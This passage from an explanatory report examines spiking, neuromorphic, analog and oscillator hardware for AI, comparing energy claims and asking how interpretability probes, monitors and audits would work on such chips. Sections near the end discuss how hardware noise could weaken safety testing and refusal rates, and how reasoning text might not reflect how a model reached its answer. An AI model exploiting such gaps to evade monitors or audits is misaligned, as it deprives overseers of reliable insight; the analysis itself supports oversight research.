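2. In the second step, a spike counts as 2. The first two neurons fire, giving 2 × (5 − 2) = 6.
3. In the third step, a spike counts as 4. Only the first neuron fires, giving 4 × 5 = 20.

The total is again 33. Doubling a binary number only means shifting its digits, so the chip still doesn't have to multiply.

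Designers of ordinary digital chips call this bit-serial arithmetic. The time steps are virtual, since they only encode one number, and the neurons carry no potential over from one token to the next. SpikingBrain therefore borrows event-driven signals from the brain, but its persistent state comes from linear attention rather than from its neurons.

### Converting an existing transformer

The researchers built SpikingBrain from Alibaba's open Qwen models rather than training it from scratch. They replaced most of the attention with kinds that need less computation, trained the result further, and then converted its activations to spikes. Version 1.0, released in 2025, comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses 12 billion weights per token. Version 2.0, released in April 2026, has 5 billion weights.

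The table below includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its last column gives the further change that spikes and 8-bit weights cause in average accuracy on a wider set of tests.

| Model | Original | Further training, in tokens | MMLU, original | MMLU, converted | Change from spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 150 billion | 74.2 | 65.8 | −1.2 |
| 1.0, 76B | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 billion | 75.3 | 73.6 | −1.7 |
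| 2.0, 5B | Qwen3-4B | 14 billion | 72.5 | 69.0 | −0.4 |

(Qwen2.5-7B appears with two scores because the researchers tested it with different software.)

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from changing the attention rather than from the spikes. In a controlled comparison using a model with 1.7 billion weights, new attention layers lowered the MMLU score from 61.8 to 56.1, while spikes alone lowered it only to 61.2. The new attention also gives SpikingBrain its speed. On GPUs, version 1.0 processed a million-token input 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5. At 4 million tokens, where the researchers couldn't run Qwen2.5, they estimate a speed-up of over 100 times. The spikes don't add any speed on a GPU, because the program works directly with the integer spike counts.

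Converting a transformer into a spiking model is cheap and needs little additional data. Pan and colleagues report using less than 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch, although this excludes the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba had already used to train Qwen2.5. Converting the language model for version 2.0 took 4,656 A100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9,300 at $2 an hour. This weakens one part of the hardware lottery, because a spiking model can reuse the work that went into a transformer, but suitable chips still have to be built.

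The converted model hasn't recovered all of its original ability. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain 2.0 solved 33% of the problems, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B's reasoning version. More training with the Qwen model as the teacher raised its score to 47%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to a lack of equally hard problems in their training data.

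### How sparse the spikes are

Pan and colleagues report 69% sparsity for version 1.0's 7-billion-weight model. This figure is the share of empty time steps, not of inactive neurons. Only 18.4% of activations produce no spikes at all, and the average is 1.13 spikes per activation.

The distinction matters for energy because a chip has to fetch a neuron's outgoing weights if the neuron fires even once. Firing in fewer time steps reduces the number of additions, but the chip reads fewer weights only when more neurons stay silent in every time step.

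Firing rates are also hard to compare between models because they depend on how many time steps each model uses. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes NSLLM, a model built from the recurrent language model RWKV-4. Its sparse version with 1.5 billion weights has a firing rate of only 5%, but it uses 23 time steps on average, so each activation produces about 1.16 spikes, nearly the same as in SpikingBrain 1.0. SpikingBrain 2.0 fires in 36% of its time steps. If that rate applies to all seven steps of its code, each activation produces 2.5 spikes, more than twice as many as in version 1.0.

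Developers can trade accuracy for sparsity. In version 1.0, lowering k from 4 to 2 raised the share of empty time steps from 66% to 73%, but average accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.4%.

### Energy compared with what?

The best-known energy figure for SpikingBrain 1.0 is a more than 40-fold saving, which Pan and colleagues calculated from published estimates for an older generation of chips. By those estimates, a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, the 8-bit integer version takes 0.23, and an 8-bit addition alone takes 0.03. With 1.13 spikes per activation, SpikingBrain needs about 0.034 picojoules for each weight, 43 times less than the 16-bit operation but only 6.8 times less than the 8-bit one.

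The rest of the saving comes from using 8-bit numbers, which an ordinary transformer on a GPU can also use. The 8-bit comparison is therefore the fairer measure of how much spikes save.

Both comparisons leave out the energy needed to fetch weights. The next table adds it, using the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit from the first section and a 7-billion-weight model serving one request.

| Joules per output token | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Total |
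|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 1.31 | 0.0105 | 1.32 |
| 8-bit model | 0.65 | 0.0016 | 0.66 |
| Spiking, reads every weight | 0.65 | 0.0002 | 0.65 |
| Spiking, skips silent neurons | 0.53 | 0.0002 | 0.53 |

Spikes save at most about 19% of the energy the 8-bit model uses, almost entirely because the chip reads fewer weights. Batching would remove most of this saving, as it does with other kinds of activation sparsity. Spikes would still reduce the energy used for arithmetic, but in the first section's example with 64 requests, 8-bit arithmetic accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

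In an appendix, Pan and colleagues describe their figures as idealized and give three reasons why a real chip would save less energy. Memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch a silent neuron's weights along with those of its active neighbors. The calculation also leaves out the energy used by the circuits that detect and route spikes. Finally, the average of 1.13 spikes depends on the text and the layer, so a chip designed for that average would lose efficiency whenever more neurons fired.

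For version 2.0, the researchers ran a more realistic test by designing a circuit and simulating it. They compared it with a conventional circuit for multiplying 8-bit matrices. The spiking circuit took up 70.6% less area and drew 48.1% less power at 250 megahertz and 46.5% less at 500. The saving was therefore a factor of about 1.9, compared with the theoretical 6.8.

Even this may not reduce energy use. The comparison lists each circuit's power, which is energy per second, and its area, but not how much work it completes per second. The spiking circuit receives the digits of each activation one after another, in up to seven steps. If it still finishes as quickly as the ordinary circuit, it uses about half the energy. If it takes 1.9 times as long, it uses the same amount, and if it takes seven times as long, it uses 3.7 times as much. Three spiking circuits could fit in the space of one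 ordinary circuit and finish sooner together, but this wouldn't reduce the energy for each result.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingMamba*, converted a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights to a spiking model and report that it uses 4.76 times less energy than the original. Average accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, or by 2.2 after reinforcement learning. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, report up to 13 times less energy than a model that uses 4-bit integers, which is a stricter baseline than 16 or 8 bits. They also criticize an earlier system, SpikeLLM, as a poor fit for neuromorphic hardware because it sends integers over several time steps instead of true spikes.

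### A spiking model on a reconfigurable chip

The NSLLM team ran its model on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It generated 161.8 tokens per second at a total of 27.35 watts, or 0.17 joules per token. The original RWKV-4 model, running on an NVIDIA A800 GPU for a single request, managed 74.7 tokens per second at 328.6 watts, or 4.4 joules per token. By this measure the FPGA used 26 times less energy. (The paper's figure of 19.8 compares power, excluding what each chip draws when idle.)

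The GPU seems to have run the model very inefficiently, though. It used about 20 gigabytes of memory for a model whose 16-bit weights take up 3 gigabytes. An A800 can read roughly 2 terabytes per second, enough to read those weights about 650 times each second. If better software approached that limit at the same power, the GPU would use about 0.5 joules per token, and the FPGA's advantage would shrink to a factor of three.

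The spiking model was also less accurate. The sparse version with 1.5 billion weights averaged 39.0% across six tests, compared with 45.3% for RWKV-4. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, it scored 50.2%, no better than guessing. A smaller ordinary model might have matched this accuracy while using less energy than RWKV-4.

### Saving energy without spikes

Keeping weights beside the computing units could save more energy than spikes do. IBM's NorthPole chip stores weights this way and runs models that don't use spikes. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026), a paper on regulating brain-inspired AI, cites a test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran an ordinary transformer with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each. Each card has 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the whole model fits across the 16 cards. They produced 28,356 tokens per second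 at 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. An H100 GPU used 1.7 joules per token, about 73 times as much.

The comparison favors NorthPole because its cards served 28 requests together, while the H100 served one and used 16-bit activations. If the H100 had served 28 requests at the same speed per request and the same total power, its energy use would have fallen to 0.06 joules per token, 2.6 times NorthPole's. A GPU probably wouldn't scale that well, so NorthPole's real advantage lies between 2.6 times and the reported figure.

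### Intel's Loihi 2

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 stores weights on the chip and uses event-driven computing. Its events can carry numbers, which makes them more flexible than simple spikes.

Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights and no matrix multiplication to run on the chip. On Loihi 2, the model generated text up to three times as fast as transformer-based models on an edge GPU (a small GPU for devices outside data centers) and used half the energy. The researchers also simulated the chip's low-precision arithmetic on a GPU and found it did not reduce accuracy.

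Abreu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The model has less than 1% as many weights as DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses for each token. The comparison also changes both the chip and the model, so it can't show how much of the saving comes from events, from memory on the chip or from avoiding multiplication. Results from related work are quite different. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu and colleagues cite a deployment on several Loihi 2 chips that used up to ten times less energy than edge GPUs and ran four times as fast. The deployed model had 16-bit activations, and each weight could take only three values.

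If both figures from Abreu and colleagues come from the same run, Loihi 2 drew 1.5 times as much power as the GPU, because it produced tokens three times as fast and used half as much energy on each. This could be a problem in a phone, where heat limits power, even though generating the same amount of text would use less of the battery.

Size is another obstacle to running frontier models on neuromorphic chips, because chips that avoid separate memory have to store all the weights themselves. Intel says its Hala Point computer links 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has a total of 128 billion artificial synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. At one weight per synapse, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would need 13 such machines.

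### Reading a spike count

In SpikingBrain and SpikingMamba, spikes differ only superficially, for the most part, from the activations that interpretability tools read. Huang and colleagues show that the spikes a neuron sends for one token add up exactly to the integer that the model used in training. A monitor can therefore recover the activation by adding up the spikes, restoring the sign and multiplying by the threshold.

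In the earlier example, the counts 7, −3, 0 and 1 become 0.7, −0.3, 0 and 0.1. The only loss is rounding, which changes each value by at most half the threshold. At SpikingBrain 1.0's average rate, a probe on a layer with 3,584 activations would process about 4,000 spikes per token, which takes a trivial amount of computation.

Existing tools should therefore work on these models, though this is an inference from the equations rather than an experimental result. Researchers would probably have to retrain their probes and sparse autoencoders, because the conversion also changes the weights and the attention layers. But they could do most of their work on a GPU, where they can copy and change the integer counts directly, then apply the findings to a neuromorphic chip that follows the same equations. Repeating a run could also be easier than usual, because adding integers gives the same total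 in any order.

Interventions need some care because all the activations in a group share a threshold, so changing one can alter how the program rounds the others. If a researcher raised the first activation in the example from 0.72 to 1.92, the threshold would double to 0.2. The second activation, still −0.31, would become −2 spikes and stand for −0.4 instead of −0.3. The effect is much smaller when 128 or more activations share a threshold. Circuit tracing would also have to allow for rounding, since a small change in an activation often leaves its spike count unchanged and occasionally shifts it by a whole spike.

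A monitor also needs the rule that converts spikes into values. In SpikingBrain's binary code, a single spike can represent 1, 2 or 4, depending on its time step. The designers chose this rule and published it, so it causes no difficulty.

If a network learned during training to use spike timing, researchers would have no such rule. In the first example in this section, two inputs of 0.6 made the neuron fire if they arrived three steps apart but not four. A probe that only counted inputs would give the same reading in both cases and couldn't explain the different outputs. Researchers would have to record when each spike arrived and work out which timing differences mattered, and their probes would need the whole sequence as input. Spiking language models that keep the leak and let potentials carry over between tokens could develop codes like this. SpikingBrain has neither feature, because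 removing them made training practical, and their absence also makes the model easier to interpret.

### NSLLM's claim to be more interpretable

Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim for NSLLM. They argue that turning a language model into spikes makes it more interpretable, because researchers can then study it with methods from neuroscience. They used three measures:

- Shannon entropy measures how varied a neuron's activity is. A neuron that fires in half of its time steps has an entropy of 1 bit per step, while one that fires in 5% of them has about 0.29.
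- Mutual information measures how much the activity in one layer reveals about the activity in another. The researchers compared each layer with the first.
- Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how unpredictable activity is over time.

One attention layer had the lowest Shannon entropy, and the researchers suggest that its sparse firing limits how much information it can carry. This is close to restating that the layer rarely fires, as the two-neuron example shows. The researchers also found that layers with higher entropy shared more information with the first layer. Some relationship like this is likely in any network, because a layer can't share more information than its activity contains.

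In the main experiment, the model judged sentences with and without ambiguous information. Most of the middle layers shared more information with the first layer when the text was unambiguous. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model processes unambiguous text more effectively.

However, the unambiguous sentences came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the ambiguous ones came from WinoGrande, whose sentences require the model to work out what a missing word refers to. The two sets also differ in topic, vocabulary and format, and any of these differences could have caused the result. A better test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that makes one of them ambiguous.

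The measures also failed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, a distinction that would have been much more useful for monitoring. This may be partly due to the model. The two smaller NSLLMs, with 169 million and 1.5 billion weights, both scored about 51% on WinoGrande. If the experiment used one of them, its correct answers on that test were mostly lucky guesses, so there may have been no difference to detect.

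These measures describe whole layers, so they don't identify what a neuron represents, how neurons combine to produce an answer or what would happen if a neuron were changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that spikes make it easier to trace information from neuron to neuron and to intervene, but they did neither in their experiment. The entropy calculation doesn't require spikes either. NSLLM produces its spikes by rounding activations to integers, and researchers could round an ordinary transformer's activations and calculate their entropy in the same way. Comparing the two models on the same text would show whether converting to spikes had made the model easier to interpret.

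### Why audits may fit badly

Kashif and colleagues argue that regulators designed their methods for models with fixed weights running on conventional chips. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also requires developers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work and what data they were trained on. Neuromorphic systems could undermine each of these methods, although SpikingBrain leaves them mostly intact.

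| Method | Problem for neuromorphic systems | Does SpikingBrain have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Spikes replace standard arithmetic | No, training took place on GPUs |
| Inspecting weights | Weights change during use | No, weights stay fixed |
| Documenting training data | The system keeps learning from its surroundings | No, training ends before use |

Regulators can estimate the training computation for SpikingBrain 1.0 in the usual way, by counting six operations per weight per token. By this estimate, training Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was converted from, took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, and the conversion added less than 1%. A threshold based on training computation would be harder to apply to a model that did most of its learning on a neuromorphic chip.

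Kashif and colleagues use NorthPole's efficiency as evidence that counting operations misses what such chips can do. But the test used an ordinary transformer, which needs the same number of operations on any chip. NorthPole uses less energy per operation, so the example shows that operation counts are a poor guide to energy use, but not that they are a poor guide to what a model can do.

The argument is much stronger for systems that learn during use. Intel built the first Loihi so that its connections could change on the chip. If a medical monitor adapted to its patient in this way, the network that inspectors approved in January would have changed by June, and no two patients would have the same one. Tests based only on inputs and outputs would soon be out of date, and inspectors might not be able to copy the weights to study them elsewhere. Kashif and colleagues add that small differences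 between weights can change how the whole network behaves, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

One proposal is for regulators to track the share of connections that change over a given period. Many neuromorphic chips can signal whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so a log of these signals could show a sudden burst of learning or possible tampering without revealing the weights. An operator could then restrict the system until someone had checked it.

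This would be a useful alarm, but a low reading wouldn't prove a system was safe. If 1,000 of a network's billion connections changed, the reading would be only one in a million, yet those connections might control whether the system obeyed a safety rule. Inspectors would also need to know which connections had changed and repeat their tests on the altered network.

Kashif and colleagues also suggest that makers of chips for small devices publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard test. They cite results in which Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, while GPUs used 10 to 30 millijoules. The gap is 4,000- to 12,000-fold, compared with twofold for the language model that Abreu and colleagues tested. Recognizing a digit takes so little work that a large GPU spends most of its energy on overhead. A published figure would therefore help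 buyers only if the test resembled their intended use.

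## Analog computers that calculate with physics

Neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 borrow ideas from the brain but still do digital arithmetic. In an analog computer, a physical process produces the answer, such as currents adding up in a wire. Analog computing could use far less energy, but physical quantities are never exact and no two devices behave identically, which is a problem for tools that depend on exact numbers and identical copies.

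### Multiplying with voltages and currents

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The devices form a grid. The chip applies each input as a voltage along one row, and by Ohm's law every device passes a current equal to its conductance times that voltage. The currents in each column flow into a shared wire and add up:

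I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

Here V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance of the device where row i meets column j, and I_j is the total current in column j. The grid multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step, without moving any weights.

Suppose a two-by-two grid receives 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2. The chip can't set conductances perfectly, so the results are slightly off. (Conductances are in microsiemens and currents in microamps.)

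| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, intended conductance | 10 | 30 |
| Row 2, intended conductance | 20 | 5 |
| Intended current | 4.00 | 6.50 |
| Row 1, actual conductance | 10.5 | 29.1 |
| Row 2, actual conductance | 20.6 | 5.4 |
| Actual current | 4.16 | 6.36 |

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM and ETH Zürich, distinguishes errors that stay the same from errors that change. Programming noise is the error left after the chip sets, checks and adjusts a conductance. It makes column A's current about 4.16 every time. Read noise varies from moment to moment, so one reading might be 4.15 and the next 4.17. In some devices the conductance also drifts downward over time.

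### The price of returning to digital

The rest of the model uses digital numbers, so converters turn each input into a voltage and each column's current back into a number. An 8-bit converter that covers 0 to 10 microamps can distinguish steps of about 0.04 microamps. Finer steps require more power and area, both of which grow exponentially with an analog circuit's precision, according to Büchel and colleagues.

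*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review, describes an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) can use more energy than the analog calculation itself. For example, if a grid uses 1% of the energy of digital arithmetic and its converters use another 9%, the total is 10%, and the energy advantage falls from 100-fold to tenfold.

Larger grids reduce the problem, because one conversion covers a whole column of multiplications. But existing grids are much smaller than a language model's matrices. If each grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 256 grids. The chip must then convert 16 partial sums for every output, so it converts 65,536 currents instead of 4,096.

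According to the review, an ideal chip would keep all intermediate activations in analog form and convert only the final output to digital. This would save most of the conversion energy but remove the digital activation values that interpretability tools use.

Analog grids also leave some of a transformer's energy use unchanged. Büchel and colleagues assume that digital circuits still compute attention and store the keys and values. In the first section's example with 64 requests, even grids that used no energy would therefore save only about half of the total.

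Density may be the main advantage of analog chips over digital ones such as NorthPole, which also avoid fetching weights. Büchel and colleagues expect stacked analog memory to hold up to trillions of weights in a small space. They cite an estimate that such a system could run mixture-of-experts models up to 1,000 times as efficiently as GPUs, but they did not measure energy use.

### Language models with noisy weights

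Büchel and colleagues tested whether two language models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and a Llama model (1 billion), could tolerate analog noise. They simulated the noise based on measurements of an IBM chip with 64 analog cores. When the models had not been prepared for the noise, Phi-3-mini's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 62.0 and Llama's from 45.5 to 35.7.

The researchers then trained each model to tolerate noise. They had the original model generate 20 billion tokens and trained a copy to match its predictions while adding random errors to the copy's weights. They also limited how large any weight could grow, because one very large weight means the chip has to store the others as low conductances, where noise matters more. The scores under noise rose to 66.2 and 40.9. With 4-bit weights on a digital chip, the retrained Phi-3-mini scored 66.6, so a 4-bit digital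 chip is a fairer energy baseline for analog hardware than a 16-bit GPU.

Tests on physical chips have since reached larger models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large language models stopped at 1 to 3 billion weights. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported measurements for two models with 8 billion weights, using a cluster of 16 analog chips. The chips computed the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward parts, and digital processors did the rest.

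One of the two, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion language model. It starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many passes, usually beginning with the words it assigns the highest probability. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Source of noise | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Simulation | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | Simulation | 76.2 | 71.4 |
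| Llama-3.2-1B | Simulation | 45.8 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | Simulation | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chips | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, 256 passes | Chips | 70.2 | 62.8 |

Feng and colleagues think LLaDA lost less because it can put off uncertain choices. An ordinary model commits to each token immediately, so one wrong word affects everything after it. When the researchers forced a small diffusion model to commit to a token at the start instead of in round 8, the mismatch that followed rose from 0.265 to 0.835. The flexible order could also make diffusion models harder to interpret, because a model could settle on its answer before it fills in the reasoning, which would make the text weaker evidence of how it reached that answer.

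The robustness also takes more energy. With 64 passes, LLaDA used 0.41 joules per answer, and noise cut its score by 40%. With 512 passes, it used 3.15 joules per answer, and noise cut its score by only 4%.

The paper gives no GPU figure for the same task. At the H100's energy per bit, reading 8 billion 8-bit weights 256 times would take about 190 joules, compared with a reported total of 1.59 joules for the analog system. But that total averages only 0.57 watts over 2.81 seconds, which is very little for 16 chips and their digital processors. The reported total may cover only part of the work, so it is weak evidence for a 100-fold saving.

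### Computing with oscillators

Unconventional AI, a startup run by Naveen Rao, wants to replace digital arithmetic with oscillators, circuits that repeat a cycle at a steady rate. In June 2026 it released Un-0, an image generator based on a simulated network of them. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) gives the rule for how each oscillator moves:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

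The phase θ_i is oscillator i's position in its cycle, ω_i is its natural speed, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Training sets ω_i and K_ij.

Two oscillators can show how this kind of computation works. If they pull on each other with equal strength K and their natural speeds differ by Δω, the gap φ between their phases changes at the rate Δω − 2K sin φ. The gap stops changing when sin φ = Δω / 2K. With Δω = 1, the oscillators settle 30 degrees apart if K = 1 and 210 degrees apart, close to opposite phases, if K = −1. Settling solves the equation for φ, an angle that a circuit can measure. With thousands of oscillators, training can adjust the couplings so that the final pattern of angles encodes a picture.

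Un-0 makes an image in four steps:

1. The program gives the main group of oscillators random phases.
2. It sets the phases of a smaller group to a pattern that stands for a category, such as jellyfish.
3. The smaller group pulls on the main group, whose members also pull on one another, until a fixed time.
4. The program records the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

The company measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and gives better images lower scores. On 64 × 64-pixel images, Un-0 scored 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators and 6.74 with 16,384, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. Those scores are close to those of leading methods when they first appeared. The company says that conventional generators are still better and need fewer weights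 for the same quality. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* compares Un-0 to Stable Diffusion, but that comparison goes further than the results support, because they cover only tiny images from fixed categories.

All six Un-0 models ran as software simulations on conventional computers, as SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) also reports. Unconventional AI had not built a chip when it released the models. Rao forecasts that the approach could ultimately cut power use by a factor of a thousand. In its post, the company goes further and says that Un-0 "validates" the greater efficiency of physical hardware. A simulation can show that such a network makes recognizable images, but not how much energy a chip would use.

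A thousandfold saving for the whole system would also depend on the energy used by the parts around the oscillators. If the decoder and other digital parts took 2% of a conventional system's energy and their consumption stayed the same, the total saving could not exceed a factor of 50, even if the oscillators used no energy.

Building enough oscillators may be easier than connecting them. Leong (2026) reports in *105,000 Synced Nano-Oscillators Offer Blazing-Fast Silicon Transistor Alternative* that a team led by IIT Bhubaneswar in India synchronized more than 105,000 magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds. But Un-0 needs oscillators that settle into different patterns on demand, not just synchronize. If every pair of oscillators in its largest model had a separate coupling in each direction, a chip would need about 268 million adjustable connections.

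### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a more radical possibility, in which a network learns to use the quirks of one device and its weights are useful only on that device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's description of such a computation as mortal, because "it dies with the hardware." In ordinary computing, any suitable machine can run the same weights, so what a network has learned outlives the hardware, and Hinton calls this knowledge immortal.

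Suppose a device should multiply its input by 0.6, but its circuits amplify every signal by an unknown factor of 1.2. Training adjusts the weight to 0.5, which makes the output correct. With the same weight, a second device with a factor of 0.8 multiplies its input by 0.4, which is a third too low. Neither device is faulty, and each can be trained without measuring its factor.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains how analog computers could save energy. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to make every copy behave identically. A system that learned to use its own irregularities could run at very low power. But backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, normally requires a good model of the hardware, and such a system would need a learning algorithm that works without one. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired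 Machine Learning* (2024) covers alternatives that can work around differences between devices, though they tie each network to its own hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need this approach.

A lab trains the analog language models above digitally and then programs the result into chips. It keeps a readable original, so the models are not mortal in Hinton's sense. Büchel and colleagues' results suggest that developers can come close to training a network once and copying it to many analog devices. Their retrained Phi-3-mini averaged 68.4 without noise and 66.2 across ten random sets of programming errors, each representing a separately programmed chip. The review of analog computing is more pessimistic and says that developers can't simply copy a trained network this way.

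Some systems fall between these cases. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep a model's original weights fixed on analog grids and train a small set of extra weights to suit both a new task and the hardware's errors. The digital original would still describe most of such a model, but not the extra weights adapted to its chip.

### Hardware that assembles itself

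Self-assembled hardware makes copying even harder. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster discuss nanowire networks, which researchers make by dropping liquid full of tiny wires onto an insulating surface. The wires land at random, so every network is unique. Electrical signals strengthen or weaken the junctions between wires and can rewire the network. Manufacturing could be cheap because it doesn't need the precision of a chip factory, and this would also make the devices harder for governments to track.

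Rager and Webster knew of no research on interpreting AI at the hardware level. They were particularly concerned about reservoir computing, which sends signals through a random physical network that remains a black box and trains only a simple layer that reads the outputs.

They expect that developers would instead train nanowire devices with an external digital computer, which searches for settings that make the device give the right outputs. The device then runs alone. Rager and Webster suggest keeping the digital trainer as a reference for understanding the device. This could help, but a trainer only has to predict how the outputs respond to the settings, and it could do that well without representing what happens at any particular junction.

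No one yet knew how to control the rewiring of nanowire networks well enough for serious AI applications, so they were far from competing with GPUs. They are still a useful extreme case for interpretability, because researchers can measure them only through a limited number of electrical contacts, and many different internal states could produce the same readings.

### Reading analog signals

Neither Büchel and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested whether probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching work under analog noise, so the claims below about these tools are inferences from how the hardware works.

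Both groups' designs convert the result of every matrix product back to digital form, which uses a lot of energy. Because of this conversion, the residual stream is still a list of numbers that a program can copy and change, so most interpretability tools could work as they do on a GPU.

On a fully analog chip, engineers could add sensors at the points a monitor reads. In a model with Llama-3-8B's layout, the matrix products in all 32 layers have about 1.4 million outputs per token. Reading one 4,096-number vector would take only 0.3% as many analog-to-digital conversions as reading all the outputs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, as a column of analog devices does, so the chip could calculate the probe's result in an extra column and convert only that number.

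Engineers can't move sensors once they're built into a chip, though. If researchers later discovered that a different layer held the important information, they would need a new chip. Circuit tracing needs activations from every layer, which would bring back most of the conversions. A lab could limit the cost by making a few fully instrumented chips for research and cheaper ones for everyday use, as long as both kinds behaved alike.

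Un-0's design would be harder to trace than a transformer even with perfect sensors, because the main oscillators all influence one another continuously instead of layer by layer. Recording the phases of 16,384 oscillators once takes 16,384 measurements, and following how an image forms over 1,000 moments would take about 16 million. The simulation doesn't need these measurements, because a program can save every phase and restart from the same point.

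### Runs that don't repeat

Read noise makes activation patching expensive, because researchers have to average over many runs. Suppose a patch raises the score for the right answer by 0.1, while noise shifts that score by about 0.5 from run to run. The uncertainty in the average difference after n runs of each version is

0.5 × √(2/n)

With one run of each, the uncertainty is 0.7, which is too large to detect the effect. Reducing it to 0.025 takes 800 runs of each. That is practical for one patch, but testing 1,000 components separately would take about 800,000 runs. Researchers would also have to compare the scores for a single token, because one changed word can change the rest of a long answer.

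Averaging doesn't remove programming noise, because it stays the same in every run on a given chip. This helps with patching, since both runs contain the same errors. Büchel and colleagues focused on programming noise because it dominates in the IBM chip they modeled. If other analog chips are similar, repeating a run on one chip will be easier than applying the result to another.

Noise also affects the search for dangerous inputs. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) studies adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to fool a model. If noise makes these inputs harder for attackers to find, it could also make them harder for safety testers to find.

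### Finding a copy to experiment on

A probe trained on the digital version of a model might still work on an analog chip. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the typical error was about 15% of each weight, which produces an error of roughly 15% of the output's size in one matrix product. That error is spread over all 4,096 entries, so only about 0.2% of the output's size falls along any one direction that a probe reads. But errors build up over many layers, and Llama-3-8B's drop on math problems shows that the total can be serious. A lab would have to check its probes on real chips and might have to retrain them as conductances drifted.

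A digital twin, a simulation of one particular device, would be more precise. Engineers can build one for a grid by applying a voltage to one row at a time and measuring the currents. In the two-by-two example, 0.2 volts on row 1 alone gives currents of 2.1 and 5.82 microamps, so the actual conductances in that row are 10.5 and 29.1 microsiemens. A 4,096-row matrix takes 4,096 such measurements, and repeating them reduces read noise. Researchers could then run any of the usual tools on the digital copy, which includes the chip's errors.

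Finding which weights are inaccurate on a particular chip requires measuring that chip. Feng and colleagues fitted a noise model that closely matches the overall distribution of errors on their chips, but such a model only describes a typical chip.

Twins are less reliable for oscillators. With Δω = 1, two oscillators with a coupling of 0.51 lock together about 79 degrees apart, but with a coupling of 0.49 they never lock. A 4% error in measuring one coupling could therefore make the twin behave quite differently from the device. For nanowire networks, nobody can measure each junction separately, so a twin could match the network's outputs and still be wrong about what happens inside it.

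Even small differences between chips could matter for safety. Büchel and colleagues tested how often Phi-3-mini refused harmful requests. The original model refused 82%. With simulated programming noise, the average fell to 73%, with a spread of ±6.7 percentage points across the ten sets of errors, so a safety test on one chip would be a poor guide to the next. After the training for noise, the average was 81% and the spread ±2.5 points. A manufacturer could also run the refusal test on every chip and reprogram those that scored too low. It could not reprogram them if the hardware held the only copy of what the model had learned.

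## The biological brain as a test of readability

The human brain has most of the features that brain-like designs borrow, from sparse activity to analog computing, and nobody can copy what it knows onto other hardware. Neuroscientists find brains much harder to understand than AI researchers find transformers, so these features are not enough to make a system easy to read. People disagree about whether the cause is the brain's design or only the difficulty of measuring living tissue. The answer matters for AI because running a brain-like system on a digital computer would remove the measurement problem but keep the design.

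### The case for matrices

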